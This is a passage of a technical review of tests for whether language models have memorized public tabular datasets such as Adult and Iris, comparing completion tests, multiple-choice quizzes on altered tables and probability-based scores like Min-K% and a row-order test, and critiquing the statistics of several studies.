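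Size probably explains much of the difference among the older tables. The four whose middle rows the models could reproduce have fewer than 1,000 rows each. Housing has 20,640, and Adult has 48,842 including its test file.

On Diabetes, GPT-3.5 completed only 18 of 250 rows but filled in 237 of 250 missing values. It had evidently learned most of the rows but not their order, so the row completion test alone could have made its memorization look weak.

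Models probably memorize the opening rows best because so many Jupyter notebooks print them, so the web has many more copies of those rows than of the whole file. But notebooks may not be the only source, because the usual command prints five rows in aligned columns without commas, and GPT-4 continued the Adult file for seven rows beyond the prompt in correct CSV.

Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models. Four, with between 27 and 405 billion parameters, reproduced the opening rows of Adult, but none reproduced its random rows. Iris was the only table whose random rows all five could reproduce, including the smallest, OLMo 7B.

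### Knowledge about a table and memory of its rows

A model can describe a table without having memorized its data. GPT-4, for example, could list the FICO table's column names but showed no sign of having memorized its rows. Column names appear in documentation and tutorials, and according to the PyPI page, a model could have learned them in many ways without seeing the data.

*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes a header test on GPT-4o with a table of heart patients, and treats correct column names and "realistic rows" as signs of memorization. But a model could produce realistic rows from the column names and some medical information, so only rows that match the file would be evidence of memorization.

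Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, built their study around this distinction. They used nine tables to test 15 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to T0 and GPT-J, two older models with public training data. Three of their tests concerned knowledge, such as whether a model could list a table's columns or name a table from its columns, and six concerned memorization. In one memorization test, the prompt contained four complete rows and a fifth without its last three values, which the model had to supply. They drew these rows at random, whereas Bordt and colleagues used consecutive ones.

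A program checks whether the model passes, which makes it practical to test many models. For answers made of words, if any expected words aren't in an English dictionary, the model needs to produce only one of those. Otherwise, it must produce every expected word. For the completion tests, every missing value must appear exactly in the answer. The program also caps the answer at 16 to 512 tokens, depending on the test, so that a rambling answer is less likely to include the right words by accident.

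A model can pass some of these tests without having seen the table. One of the tests that Ronval and colleagues count as memorization requires the model to give the values of a column. A model trained on botany texts could name the species "versicolor" without having seen the Iris file, and the word is unlikely to be in an English dictionary. A single success is also enough to pass a test. Many rows of Adult end with 40 hours a week, United-States and an income of at most $50,000. If the label is one of the three missing values, a model that always gives this ending will eventually pass.

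The researchers also checked for false alarms. One of the nine tables, on thyroid cancer recurrence, came out after all the models had finished training, and none of them showed any knowledge of it.

Ronval and colleagues also designed a test in which the model only has to recognize a row. They took 50 real rows from each table and made 50 false ones by replacing one value in a row with a value from the same column of another row. The prompt includes one example of each kind and asks the model to answer yes if a row is original and no if it isn't. Random answers would be right half the time.

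| Model | Contamination score (0 to 1) | Accuracy at recognizing rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-J | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| T0 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The contamination score comes from the other nine tests. Four of the five closed models did clearly better than chance at recognizing rows. With 100 rows from each of nine tables, the standard error is under two percentage points. But a model can spot some false rows without having seen the table, such as a row in Adult where a swap has changed a husband's sex to female. An accuracy of 0.60 could therefore reflect general knowledge as well as memory.

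Low scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information, even on tests that Gemini 1.0 had passed, and Gemma 2 sometimes wrote code instead of answering. The original Gemma scored 0.17 at recognizing rows, far below chance, probably because many of its answers were neither yes nor no. Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. Those models are also better at following instructions, which would raise their scores even if all 15 models had trained on the same tables.

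GPT-4 failed more completion tests in this study than in the earlier work by Bordt and colleagues. Ronval and colleagues point to differences in procedure and to their requirement of an exact match, whereas the earlier work used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. The second reason seems doubtful, because Bordt and colleagues counted a row as correct only if that distance was zero. The random choice of rows is a more likely reason, since it removes the clue that the preceding rows provide.

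### A rerun on open models

Silvestri and colleagues repeated the four tests on six open models with the package's default settings. On Adult, every model completed 0 of 250 rows and 0 of 250 missing values. On Iris, the results varied widely:

| Model | Iris rows completed | First tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 182 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Qwen-7B | 109 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
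| GPT-OSS | 48 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Llama-8B | 5 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Qwen-14B | 1 of 250 | 0 of 250 |

The last column can't be right. Silvestri and colleagues describe the first token test as row completion with only the first token scored. Every correctly completed row begins with a correct first token, so Qwen-32B should have scored about 182. Even a model that had never seen Iris should have scored well above zero, because Bordt and colleagues got half of the first tokens right with a simple statistical method. The score is also 0 of 250 for every model on Adult and Titanic. A fault in the scoring is much more likely than 18 real zeros, so these figures should not count as evidence that the models had not memorized the tables.

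Iris has only 150 rows, so some of the 250 prompts must have targeted the same row, and the 182 successes must include repeats. Qwen-14B completed only one row, which is strange because the smaller Qwen-7B completed 109. The two may have trained on different data, but Qwen-14B may simply have answered in the wrong format. For models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the older documentation recommended testing base models, which haven't had chat training.

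Silvestri and colleagues call the lack of detectable memorization on Adult unexpected because the table is so common. But GPT-4 had also failed to complete any of Adult's random rows. The new result is that these models also failed the header test on Adult, which the larger open models had passed. Silvestri and colleagues are still right in their main criticism that the tests have no rule for deciding whether reproducing 5 rows of Iris, or 52, amounts to contamination. Although the models they tested couldn't recite a single row of Adult, their multiple-choice questions did find signs of contamination on it.

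### One expected version of the file

These tests don't require access to the training data, but they share part of the string-matching problem. The model's answer has to match the one CSV file the researcher supplies, so a model that learned the same data from a different version can fail.

Row order matters most. Suppose a model has perfectly memorized a randomly shuffled copy of Iris. For any given row, the chance that the same row follows it in both the copy and the original is 1 in 150. In 136 prompts, the model would complete only about one row correctly. The header test would fail for the same reason. Feature completion could still succeed, because it uses only one row at a time.

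Values have to match as well. If a model learned the diabetes table from a website that rounds the family history score to two decimal places, it would answer 0.63 where the file has 0.627, and the test would count this as wrong. The prompt helps with simpler formatting differences. If it shows a dozen rows that end in "Iris-setosa", a model that learned the label as "setosa" can copy the longer form.

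Wording seems to matter less than order. Ronval and colleagues repeated their memorization tests on four models using four ways of writing a row, such as "The age is 41," and "age = 41,", and the results hardly changed. But all four keep the original column names and values, so the experiment does not show what happens when those change.

The header and row completion tests would miss the women's labor table. A model could reproduce the T4 copy perfectly and still be unable to produce one complete row of the benchmark, because the copy lacks 15 of the benchmark's columns. Tabula-8B also trained on shuffled rows, so it could not learn their original order. Feature completion might work for a value that both versions contain, such as the household income of 77.0, but most columns in the prompt would be missing from the T4 copy.

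A researcher can reduce this problem by running the tests on several public versions of a table. This takes little effort because the tests need relatively few prompts, but it covers only the versions the researcher knows about.

### Results from 2026

The pattern that Bordt and colleagues found for Adult in 2024 also appears in a much newer model. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) ran tabmemcheck on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to check whether the model might copy real people's records when generating artificial ones. Given the column names and the first few characters of the first row, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 of the Adult training file. But it completed none of 25 random rows and filled in none of 25 missing values from the table's most distinctive column, a survey weight. It got 8 of 25 first tokens right, while always guessing the most common token would have gotten 7.

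Twenty-five prompts are too few to rule out much. A model that could complete 10% of Adult's rows would still score 0 of 25 about 7% of the time. GPT-4's earlier score of 0 of 250 is more informative because it makes even a 2% rate very unlikely. Nnona also turned off the model's reasoning, which may have affected the result.

In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) used a looser test that asks for single cells and accepts values close to the right one. They first checked which of 24 public tables each model recognized well enough for the table to count as possibly leaked. There were 11 for Qwen3-14B, 9 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 3 for GPT-4o-mini. They then compared the accuracy of Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini on individual cells with the accuracy of random guesses weighted by how often each value occurs in its column.

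Only two tables gave any sign of memorization. GPT-4o-mini got 53% of the Adult cells right, against 38.5% for random guessing, and the researchers classified this result as "likely leaked". Qwen3-14B beat random guessing by about 6 points on a table of telephone customers, and they called that suspicious.

Even the Adult result is weaker than it looks, because a model can beat random guessing by always giving the most common value. In Adult's income column, about 76% of people earn at most $50,000. Always answering "at most $50,000" would therefore score 12 points higher than random guesses in those proportions, which would be right 64% of the time. That gain requires no memory of the table, and it is close to GPT-4o-mini's gain of 14.5 points.

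The negative results are doubtful for a different reason. On a table of breast cancer samples, Qwen3-14B got 1% of the cells right, while random guesses got 38%. A model that had memorized nothing from the table should do about as well as random guesses, so most of its answers were probably unusable. Grushina and colleagues see no sign of a leak in such results, but unusable answers are weak evidence of what the model had memorized.

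In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only for labels, so their test doesn't depend on the order of the file. They removed all rows of one class from the labeled examples and then asked the model to classify those rows. For Iris, this means showing two species and testing the third. An ordinary classifier scores zero because it can only give labels it has seen. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer table, and largely recovered them for Wine and a table called Bank.

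Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorization, but the model could have inferred the missing label. The labels are whole numbers, so if the examples are all labeled 0 or 1 and the new rows look different from both groups, 2 is a sensible guess. This would be easiest on tables with well-separated classes, such as Iris and Wine, where logistic regression classifies about 97% and 98% of rows correctly. Running the same test on a well-separated table released after the model's training would help settle the question. If Claude filled in the missing label there too, memory of the table could not be the reason.

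## Multiple-choice questions on original and altered tables

A model that can't write out a row of a table may still pick that row from a list. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, therefore gave models multiple-choice questions about eight public tables and altered copies of them. They first posted the study in October 2025, and the figures below come from their later revision, which also includes their rerun of the older memorization tests.

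The format resembles an earlier test for text, the *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), which used GPT-4 to replace some words in items from text datasets with synonyms. The tested model was given an original item and three rewritten versions, and had to pick the original or answer that none of them was. All the versions meant the same thing, so general knowledge was little help. A model that reliably picked the original had probably been trained on it.

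### Completion and existence questions

In a completion question, the model is given one row with about 20% of its input columns hidden. It chooses among five sets of values for the hidden cells, and only one set is correct. In an existence question, it is given five complete rows and has to pick the one that occurs in the table. The other four are copies of that row with different values in about 20% of the columns. Each false value also appears in the same column of the real table.

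Twenty percent comes to three of the 14 input columns in Adult and one of the four in Iris. The program never hides the target column, because the question would then be the benchmark's own prediction task. It gives priority to categorical columns with many evenly spread values and numerical columns with high variance.

The program also favors rows with rare values, to make it harder to find the right answer just by knowing which values are common. To score a row's rarity, it repeatedly picks a few columns at random, looks up how common the row's value is in each, and multiplies the inverses of those frequencies. If the values occur in 1%, 5% and 20% of rows, the product is 100 × 20 × 5, or 10,000. The score is the average logarithm of these products.

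The prompt names the dataset and asks the model to reason step by step before choosing a number from 1 to 5. There is no "none" option, and an unsure model has to choose "the single most plausible option". A model that doesn't remember the row will therefore try to work out the answer.

### Four versions of each table

Silvestri and colleagues prepared four versions of each table and wrote 200 completion and 200 existence questions for each version:

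| Version | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | Names, values and real rows |
| Like | The program redraws each column's values at random, independently of the other columns | Column names and roughly how common each value is |
| Swapped | Each category becomes a different category from the same column, and numbers are mirrored | Column names and the statistical links between columns |
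| Obfuscated | Column names become f1, f2 and so on, and categories become codes | Numbers and the links between columns |

Mirroring a number means subtracting it from the sum of the column's minimum and maximum:

new value = minimum + maximum − old value

Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so a 39-year-old becomes 68. The obfuscated prompt also replaces the dataset's name with "a tabular dataset".

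The questions use the same rows and hide the same columns in all four versions, so that differences in accuracy reflect the alteration rather than the choice of questions. If a model does well on the real version but not on the like version, the researchers conclude that it relies on real combinations of values. Good results on the swapped version suggest that it uses relationships between columns, and good results on the obfuscated version mean that it doesn't need meaningful names.

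### Baselines and McNemar's test

The researchers compare each model with three simple methods. The random baseline picks one of the five options at random. The other two know how common each value is in its column of the real table, but nothing about how the columns relate. For a categorical column, they estimate the probability of a value as:

p = (number of times the value occurs + 1) ÷ (number of known values in the column + number of distinct values + 1)

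For numeric columns, they divide the values into ranges and use a similar formula for each range. For each option, they then add up the log probabilities of the cells that differ between options. The deterministic baseline picks the option with the highest total. The stochastic baseline picks at random but favors options with higher totals.

A model and a baseline answer the same questions, so the researchers compare them with McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the model got right and *c* the number that only the baseline got right. If the two were equally good, each of these *n* = *b* + *c* questions would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. In its exact form, the test gives the probability of at least *b* heads in *n* tosses:

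p-value = (C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)) ÷ 2ⁿ

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* questions out of *n*. The researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.01.

Suppose a model answers 88 of 200 questions correctly and the random baseline answers 40 correctly:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 18 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 22 | 90 |

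The test uses only the counts of 70 and 22. The probability of at least 70 heads in 92 fair coin tosses is about 3 in 10 million, so the model is clearly better than the baseline. If the baseline scored 40, a model would need about 62 correct answers, or 31%, to be significantly better.

Silvestri and colleagues call a model contaminated on a table if it does significantly better than the random baseline on the real version, whether or not it beats the other two baselines.

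### Results for nine tables

They name seven models but give multiple-choice results for six, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The ninth table is a synthetic one they generated as a control. The ranges below are for the real version. The last column counts the models that significantly beat at least one of the two frequency baselines on completion.

| Table | Completion accuracy | Existence accuracy | Models flagged | Models that beat a frequency baseline |
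|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.44–0.72 | 0.25–0.52 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Titanic | 0.32–0.57 | 0.17–0.42 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Credit | 0.20–0.81 | 0.14–0.46 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Iris | 0.15–0.53 | 0.21–0.36 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Blood | 0.17–0.27 | 0.18–0.28 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Diabetes | 0.17–0.23 | 0.16–0.28 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gamma | 0.13–0.21 | 0.11–0.18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mushroom | 0.15–0.25 | 0.14–0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
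| Synthetic | 0.10–0.18 | 0.14–0.19 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The researchers see the results for Adult and Titanic as proof that their questions reveal contamination that the older tests miss. They note that larger models tend to score higher, and suggest that these models are better at exploiting what they have seen. But larger models are also better at reasoning, so the trend could come from memory or inference. The Credit results don't fit the trend very well, since the largest model, Llama-70B, scored 0.39 and Qwen-32B scored 0.81.

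Some of the individual significance results depend on how lucky the random baseline's guesses were. McNemar's test compares two sets of answers to the same questions, so the baseline has to be an actual set of guesses. On Adult's existence questions, Qwen-7B's score of 0.30 on the real version was not significant, but Llama-70B's 0.24 on the obfuscated version was. A score of 0.24 is only 48 correct answers, eight more than guessing gives on average, but the random baseline probably got only about 28 right on that version. Comparing each score with a fixed rate of 20% would avoid this problem.

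The number of questions also affects whether a score is flagged. Llama-8B scored 0.35 on both Credit and Iris but was flagged only on Credit. Iris has 150 rows, and all its reported scores match multiples of 1/75, which suggests that it had 75 questions of each kind, not 200.

### What the Adult scores measure

Adult has the clearest drop from the real version to the altered ones. These are the completion scores:

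| Model | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Llama-8B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-70B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

One of the printed completion questions shows how a model could answer without having seen the table. The row describes a married man from India who went to professional school, works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. His age, occupation and capital loss are missing, and these are the options:

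| Option | Occupation | Capital loss | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adm-clerical | 1669 | 82 |
| 2 | Farming-fishing | 2282 | 84 |
| 3 | Prof-specialty | 2415 | 39 |
| 4 | Farming-fishing | 1421 | 37 |
| 5 | Farming-fishing | 1411 | 62 |

The answer is option 3, and anyone who reads the question carefully would choose it. The row's education is "Prof-school", and only this option has a matching occupation, "Prof-specialty". A man who works 67 hours a week is also much more likely to be 39 than 82 or 84.

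Knowing how common the values are would probably also be enough. Professional specialties are among the most common occupations in Adult, and 39 is a common age. The false values seem to be drawn from the column's distinct values regardless of how often each occurs, since most people in Adult have no capital loss and very few are over 80. This could explain why no model did significantly better than either frequency baseline on Adult, even though the questions favor rare rows.

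The like version provides further evidence against memory as the main explanation. Its rows are random combinations of values, so a model can't have memorized them. Yet the models averaged 0.47 on its completion questions, compared with 0.58 on the real ones, keeping about 70% of their advantage over random guessing. On existence questions, they did slightly better on the like version (0.40) than on the real one (0.36).

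The gap in completion scores could come from memorized rows or from ordinary knowledge. Professional school and a professional job appear together in the real version, while the "like" version breaks up such pairs. The low scores on the obfuscated version are just as ambiguous, because replacing "Prof-school" with c14 and "Prof-specialty" with c1 removes both the wording a model might have memorized and the meaning it could use to infer the answer.

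On the swapped version, the models scored 0.09 to 0.15 on Adult's existence questions, which is worse than random guessing, so they must have been systematically avoiding the right answer. Swapping can make a correct row look implausible, for instance by turning a capital gain of zero into the largest gain in the table. If the models were choosing the most plausible row, as the prompt suggests, they would often reject such a row.

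The existence question printed for Adult needs more specific knowledge. It describes an 81-year-old widow from Hungary with a bachelor's degree. The five options differ in her type of employer, a survey weight and a number that encodes education, which is 8, 13, 8, 15 and 16 respectively. Adult always codes a bachelor's degree as 13, so the second option must be right. A model relying on common sense might choose 16, the usual number of years of schooling for an American bachelor's degree. A model that knows the code has learned something about Adult, but it could have learned it from a tutorial without seeing any of the table's rows.

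Silvestri and colleagues regard any prior knowledge of a dataset that raises a score as a problem for evaluation. That view is reasonable for the education code, but it doesn't apply to the first question, which a model can answer with knowledge it would also use on a new table.

### Why 20% may be the wrong comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain when picking the true item from a list is valid evidence of training. Suppose somebody draws an item at random from a set of *N* candidates and publishes only that one. A model whose training did not depend on the choice will rank the published item among its top *k* candidates with a probability of at most:

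false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

With five candidates and one correct answer, chance accuracy is 20%. But this baseline holds only if the true item comes from the same random draw as the alternatives. In the table questions, the true row describes a real person or flower, and a program made up the alternatives afterward. A model can exceed 20% simply because the values in a real row fit together better than those in the made-up rows.

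A random draw isn't enough if other texts repeat the result. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still prefer "Harry Potter", because it would have seen the name in Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The education code in the Adult dataset is a similar case.

Other work suggests that general knowledge helps language models fill in some missing values more than others. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) finds that the models do this well on public real-world tables and credits their background knowledge. Because the tables were public, contamination could also have contributed. *LDI* (2025), which presents a method for filling in text-heavy tables, also tests a model without any example rows. The model was competitive on some tables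 but did much worse on the Zomato table, where the right values depended on details specific to that dataset.

The difference between flagged and unflagged tables may therefore partly reflect how easy their values are to guess. Most people know something about jobs, education and the passengers on the Titanic, but few could guess a missing measurement in Gamma, a table of telescope data, from the rest of the row.

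### Credit and Diabetes without their names

Gorla and Puduppully summarize the first version of the study as finding contamination effects in tables with meaningful column names or categories. The revised results for Credit, a table of credit card customers in Taiwan, don't fit that description. Four of the six models did better on completion questions after the names were removed:

| Model | Real | Like | Obfuscated | Real, half the columns hidden |
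|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Llama-70B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.68 | not reported |

The researchers take high obfuscated scores to mean that the models don't depend on names. These scores don't show that the models remember the table. Credit lists each customer's bills for six consecutive months, which are often similar. If one bill is hidden and the others are around 50,000, an option of about 50,000 is a good guess, whatever the column is called. The program also tends to hide high-variance columns, which probably include the bills.

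This explanation fits the other columns too. The like version mixes up different customers' bills, and the scores fall. When half the columns are hidden, fewer neighboring bills remain visible, and nearly all the scores fall to about chance. On the swapped version, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.32. Each bill column has its own minimum and maximum, so mirroring can turn two similar bills into very different numbers.

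Memorization could still explain part of the results. Obfuscation leaves the numbers in Credit unchanged, so a model that had memorized a row could recognize it without the names. Qwen-32B's score of 0.81 on the real version is the most likely to reflect memorization, because it beat a frequency baseline and fell to 0.53 without the names. But memorization does not easily explain why the other four models scored higher without the names.

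No model did significantly better than random guessing on the real Diabetes table, but on the obfuscated version Qwen-7B scored 0.41, Llama-8B 0.36 and Llama-70B 0.42, all significantly above chance. Perhaps removing the medical terms made the models rely more on comparing the numbers. Whatever the reason, something other than familiarity with the original table can produce a significant score.

### Reading the baselines together

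The frequency baselines and the altered versions allow a more cautious interpretation than a simple yes or no. The researchers flag a table if a model beats random guessing, and they take beating the frequency baselines to show that the model knows more than how common each value is. On Titanic, four models beat at least one of those baselines, so the researchers conclude that the contamination is not just statistical knowledge.

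That partly answers the objection about Adult, where no model did. But beating a frequency baseline doesn't show that a model remembers rows. These baselines ignore the visible part of the row, so they can't match a professional job to a professional education. A fairer baseline would learn the relationships between columns from other rows of the table and then answer the same questions.

On the Titanic dataset, two models also beat a frequency baseline on the "like" version, which lists invented passengers. Llama-70B scored 0.54 on that version and 0.57 on the real passengers.

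A frequency baseline can also be weaker than random guessing, because the questions favor rows with uncommon values. This probably happened on Iris, where Llama-8B beat a frequency baseline but not the random one. Iris still has the most suggestive results of the four flagged tables. Qwen-14B scored 0.47 on the real version and 0.19 on both the like and obfuscated versions, so its success depended on having the real rows together with their real names.

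Even there, knowing the species narrows the options considerably. One printed question asks for the sepal length of an *Iris setosa* flower and offers 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0 centimeters. The average for the species is about 5.0, so the only plausible options are 5.0 and 5.1, the right answer. A model relying only on the typical size of each species would get about half of such questions right, and the highest score on Iris was 0.53.

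### Controls that could separate memory from knowledge

The synthetic table has 50,000 rows of artificial numbers and categories. Silvestri and colleagues included it to check that their method doesn't report contamination where none is possible. The method passed, which rules out some faults, such as an answer format that reveals the correct option. But general knowledge can't help a model answer questions about columns with no real-world meaning, so the result doesn't show how a model would do on an unfamiliar table about people.

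A real table published after the models were trained would test this directly. Ronval and colleagues used such a table, on thyroid cancer, as a control for their own tests. For Adult, recent census records with similar columns would be a good choice. If the models also scored around 0.6 on those records, we could infer little about contamination from the Adult scores. If they scored close to 0.2, memory of Adult would be a much better explanation.

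Zhang and colleagues warn that newer data can differ from older data in other ways, which makes this kind of comparison unreliable as proof. Jobs and incomes have changed since the 1990s, for example, and a new table may simply be harder to guess. Training the same model with and without a particular table would avoid the problem. Golchin and Surdeanu did something similar for text. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were newer than the models, and then gave them quizzes of 100 items:

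| Share of quiz items in the training data | Highest contamination estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70–87% |
| 50% | 47–49% |
| 0% | 2–5% |

The low estimates in the last row show that the text quiz rarely gives false positives, at least for these models and datasets. The "none" option probably helps, because a model that doesn't recognize an item doesn't have to guess. Golchin and Surdeanu also adjust for a model's preference for certain positions. When they gave GPT-4 100 questions without an original among the options, it chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times and never chose the other three options. They therefore put the originals in positions that the model rarely chose. Silvestri and colleagues shuffle the options instead.

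A researcher could train a model on half the rows of a new table and ask it questions about both halves. The score on the unseen half would measure how much the model can infer, and any extra accuracy on the other half would come from training on those rows. Silvestri and colleagues have not published such a calibration, but they call for more sensitive tests that are controlled enough to avoid false alarms from "superficial dataset regularities".

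People who publish new tables could also make them easier to test by adding a random nine-digit number to each row, much as Zhang and colleagues suggest a news site could do for each article. General knowledge wouldn't help a model choose the right number from five randomly drawn ones, so a model that hadn't seen the table would be expected to score 20%. This would work only if the copy in the training data kept the column, and it can't help with Adult or Titanic, which have been public for decades.

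Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that a table is free of contamination. No model did better than chance on Mushroom, for example, but they note that it has been public for so long that models have probably seen it. They recommend reporting contaminated tables and interpreting their scores cautiously instead of discarding the tables. The evidence on Adult supports such caution, but it doesn't establish that any of the six models remembers the table's rows.

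## Tests based on the probabilities a model assigns to rows

Prompting a model for a row, or giving it options to choose from, reveals only its preferred answer. If training on a table raised the probability of a correct value from 1% to 20%, the model would usually still give a different value, and the table would look unmemorized. Tests based on token probabilities can detect such increases. A researcher running them must be able to submit any text and read the probability of each token, but doesn't need to see the model's parameters or training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls this gray-box access. Open-weight models allow these tests, but many commercial services don't.

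### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how improbable the tokens of a text are on average:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a score called Min-K% that uses only a text's least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few very improbable words, and that a text from the training data is less likely to.

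Min-K% = sum of log p over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities ÷ number of those tokens

A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues set k to 20 and tested the score on Wikipedia articles about events. The models had probably trained on the older articles, but the newer ones appeared after the models did. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random training text is scored as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text. Across five models, the AUC averaged 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for the loss, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

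Paraphrasing the articles with ChatGPT barely lowered Min-K%'s AUC. This may be because the score is robust to rewording, or because text about older events is easier for these models to predict, whether or not they trained on a particular article.

### Easy tokens in tables

Most of a serialized row is easy to predict. Consider two cells from the women's labor table, "The city is 1. The nwifeinc is 77.0." If each word, number and period is one token, there are ten tokens. Once a prompt contains a few rows of the table, the column names and punctuation are nearly certain, and 1 is a common value for city. Suppose nine of the tokens have a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model trained on the row, so that only the probability of the income changes:

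| Row | Probability of its income | Loss | Min-K% (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 0.01 | 0.56 | −2.36 |
| In the training data | 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.86 |
| Not in the training data, but with a common income | 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.86 |

Both scores depend on a single token, and an unseen row with a common income gets the same scores as the training row. A paragraph of prose has many more words whose probabilities could show whether the model was trained on it.

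Easy tokens also distort comparisons between tables. A wide table of yes/no columns has a low loss because nearly every token is a column name, a punctuation mark or one of two values. A cutoff chosen for prose could flag such a table as seen even if the model had never seen it. If the prompt contains only one row, an odd column name such as nwifeinc may be the least probable token in it. Min-K% then mainly measures whether the model has seen that name, which is the same for every row.

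*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in ordinary text. Common words get high probabilities whether or not a model has seen the text, and so do words that have already appeared in it. The paper's correction gives the most weight to tokens that are rare in general but that the model predicts with high probability, and it counts only the first occurrence of each token. In a table, counting only first occurrences would remove the repeated column names, but it would also remove most of the values if they are all zeros and ones. The correction raised the AUC on Chinese patents from 0.64 to 0.70 for one model, but made little difference on Wikipedia articles.

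Min-K%++ instead adjusts for how predictable each position in the text is. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives the formula:

z = (log p − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest k% of the z values. An income that is hard to guess no longer lowers a row's score as much, because μ is also low at that position.

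### The row-order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a test's items as evidence of contamination. The items must be exchangeable, meaning that the file was equally likely to be published in any order. A model may assign a higher probability to some orders than others, but if it never trained on the file, those probabilities don't depend on which order was published.

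Suppose a table has four rows, which can be arranged in 24 orders. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to the whole text in each order. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 24th. It has a 1/24 chance (about 4%) of ranking first, so a first-place rank is modest evidence of contamination.

Larger tables have too many orders to try, so the researcher compares the published order with *m* random shuffles:

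p-value = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

The published order and the *m* shuffles make *m* + 1 orders, and without contamination the published one is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. If two of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03. With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01, however strongly the model has memorized the order.

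A second version of the test avoids that limit. It cuts the file into blocks of consecutive rows and shuffles the rows only within each block. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Suppose five blocks give differences of 2.1, 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 1.3. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.95, so:

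t = 1.0 ÷ (0.95 ÷ √5) ≈ 2.36

With five blocks, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The blocks also make the test practical for files too long for a single prompt.

Oren and colleagues checked the test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The second version of the test detected every set planted at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower, but none of the three planted once. In another experiment, they planted sets one to seven times, and detection became reliable at about four copies. They also tested five existing models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. They considered this result borderline because they had run so many tests.

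### Row order in real tables

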